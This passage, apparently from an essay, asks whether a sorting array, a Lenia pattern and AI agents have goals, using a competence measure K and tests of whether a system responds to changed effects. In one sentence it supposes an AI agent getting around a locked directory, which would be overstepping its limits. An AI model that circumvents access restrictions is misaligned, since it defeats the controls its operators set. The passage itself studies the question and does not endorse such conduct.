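On the other hand, the blind search has to respect physical constraints. If gravity is one of them, a marble at rest can only roll down, so the blind marble does exactly what the real one does and K is 0. The marble's score therefore depends on whether we count gravity as part of the problem or as part of the marble's method of solving it. The same question arises for an amoeba's chemistry. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its null model, and they think its main virtue is that it forces researchers to state such choices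 openly.

### The array, the Lenia pattern and the AI agent

The entries below are inferences from the systems' rules and from the experiments already described, not published measurements:

| System | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | How well does a goal predict its choices? | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bubble-sort array | No | Perfectly, if the goal is fewer inversions | Over 154 for 100 working cells, but often undefined with a broken one |
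| Lenia pattern O2u | Probably not | Well, if the goal is to turn away from a patch on its flank | Undefined for travel, since it has no destination, and probably huge for restoring its shape |
| AI agent | Often, especially if told what has changed | Fairly well on familiar tasks | High for successful runs, but undefined if some runs never finish |

Suppose a fault in the array moves a cell right whenever the cell requests a swap to the left. The cell would keep making the same requests regardless of the result. It responds to the order of its neighbours, but not to whether its swaps improve that order.

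The array's prediction score also depends on the chosen goal. In the array 3 4 1 2, assuming the goal is to have fewer inversions leads to the correct prediction that 4 and 1 will swap. Assuming the goal is greater sortedness after the next move leads to the wrong prediction that they won't, because the swap lowers sortedness.

K usually can't measure how robust the array is to an immovable cell, because the cell makes the fully sorted order unreachable for both bubble sort and the blind search, and the ratio of the work they need to reach it is then meaningless. An experimenter could redefine the goal as the best order still possible, but would then be choosing the goal to suit the obstacle.

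An experimenter could test whether O2u has a goal by making each turn away from a hidden region bring more of that region within O2u's reach. The update rule gives O2u no way to respond to a harmful turn by trying the opposite one, so it would probably keep turning the same way until it died or changed form. The process that created O2u adds little evidence of a goal, because nobody selected it for avoiding hidden regions. The patterns that Hamon and colleagues found are different, since their search rewarded getting past obstacles and would have kept other patterns if the obstacles had worked differently.

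The AI agents come closest to passing the test of changed effects. When Singh and colleagues made the usual method fail, the better agents found another most of the time. Agents did much better when the instructions stated the change. That condition is the fairer test, because Kenton and colleagues require the system to know that the effects of its actions have changed.

An agent's network is normally frozen while it works, which by their account should usually count against it. But the agent reads the results of its earlier actions, so it can change its plan without changing its weights. By Abel and colleagues' reasoning about adaptation, the agent adapts if its way of acting includes what it has learned during the task, but not if it is defined as a fixed rule that turns text into actions.

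The useless key gives a rough idea of how much a competing habit matters. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested chose the route with the key 67% of the time, although both routes served the goal equally well. An assumed preference for keys predicts the choice only slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.06 out of a possible 0.69.

### What an experiment could settle

The first disagreement is over whether convergence is enough to show that a system has a goal. Heylighen accepts it for systems with a suitable flow of energy, Levin would assign the system a degree of competence, and López-Díaz and Gershenson require more than either. For the marble, this is a dispute about words, because everyone agrees on where it will go and that a card will stop it, and no observation of it could show that any of these positions is wrong.

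An experimenter can test whether a system responds to the consequences of its actions by reversing the effect of an action, letting the system sense the result, and checking whether it changes course. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) sets a stricter condition, that the system must also represent how actions lead to outcomes. The homeostat might pass the reversal test but not meet this condition, because it tries random settings without predicting their effects. Which condition to require is a matter of definition, but the difference between them can be tested. If the experimenter makes the same change a second time, a system that only searches at random should need about as many tries as before, while one that has learned what its actions do should need fewer.

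An experiment could also test whether a goal is a useful description. One group of forecasters would receive only a system's supposed goal, and another only a simple account of its mechanism. Both would then predict how the system responds to disturbances that neither group had seen. If the group given the goal predicted the AI agent's responses better than the other group, but the array's responses worse, that would be a good reason to describe the two systems differently, however "goal" is defined.

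The remaining disagreement is about whether the goal must be the system's own. Biologists can test whether an organism rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, and none of the seven systems does so in the sense that López-Díaz and Gershenson require. But no experiment can show that only such systems have goals. Requiring the goal to be the system's own is of little use in predicting whether an AI agent will get around a locked directory, because an agent can pursue a goal that its user supplied, but it matters much more when asking whether anything can go well or badly for the agent itself.

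Levin would judge the vocabulary of goals by whether it leads to discoveries, which experiments can also test. But a description can inspire a useful experiment and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the clustering by looking for competence in sorting arrays, and the clustering is just as interesting if it turns out to be a by-product of speed.
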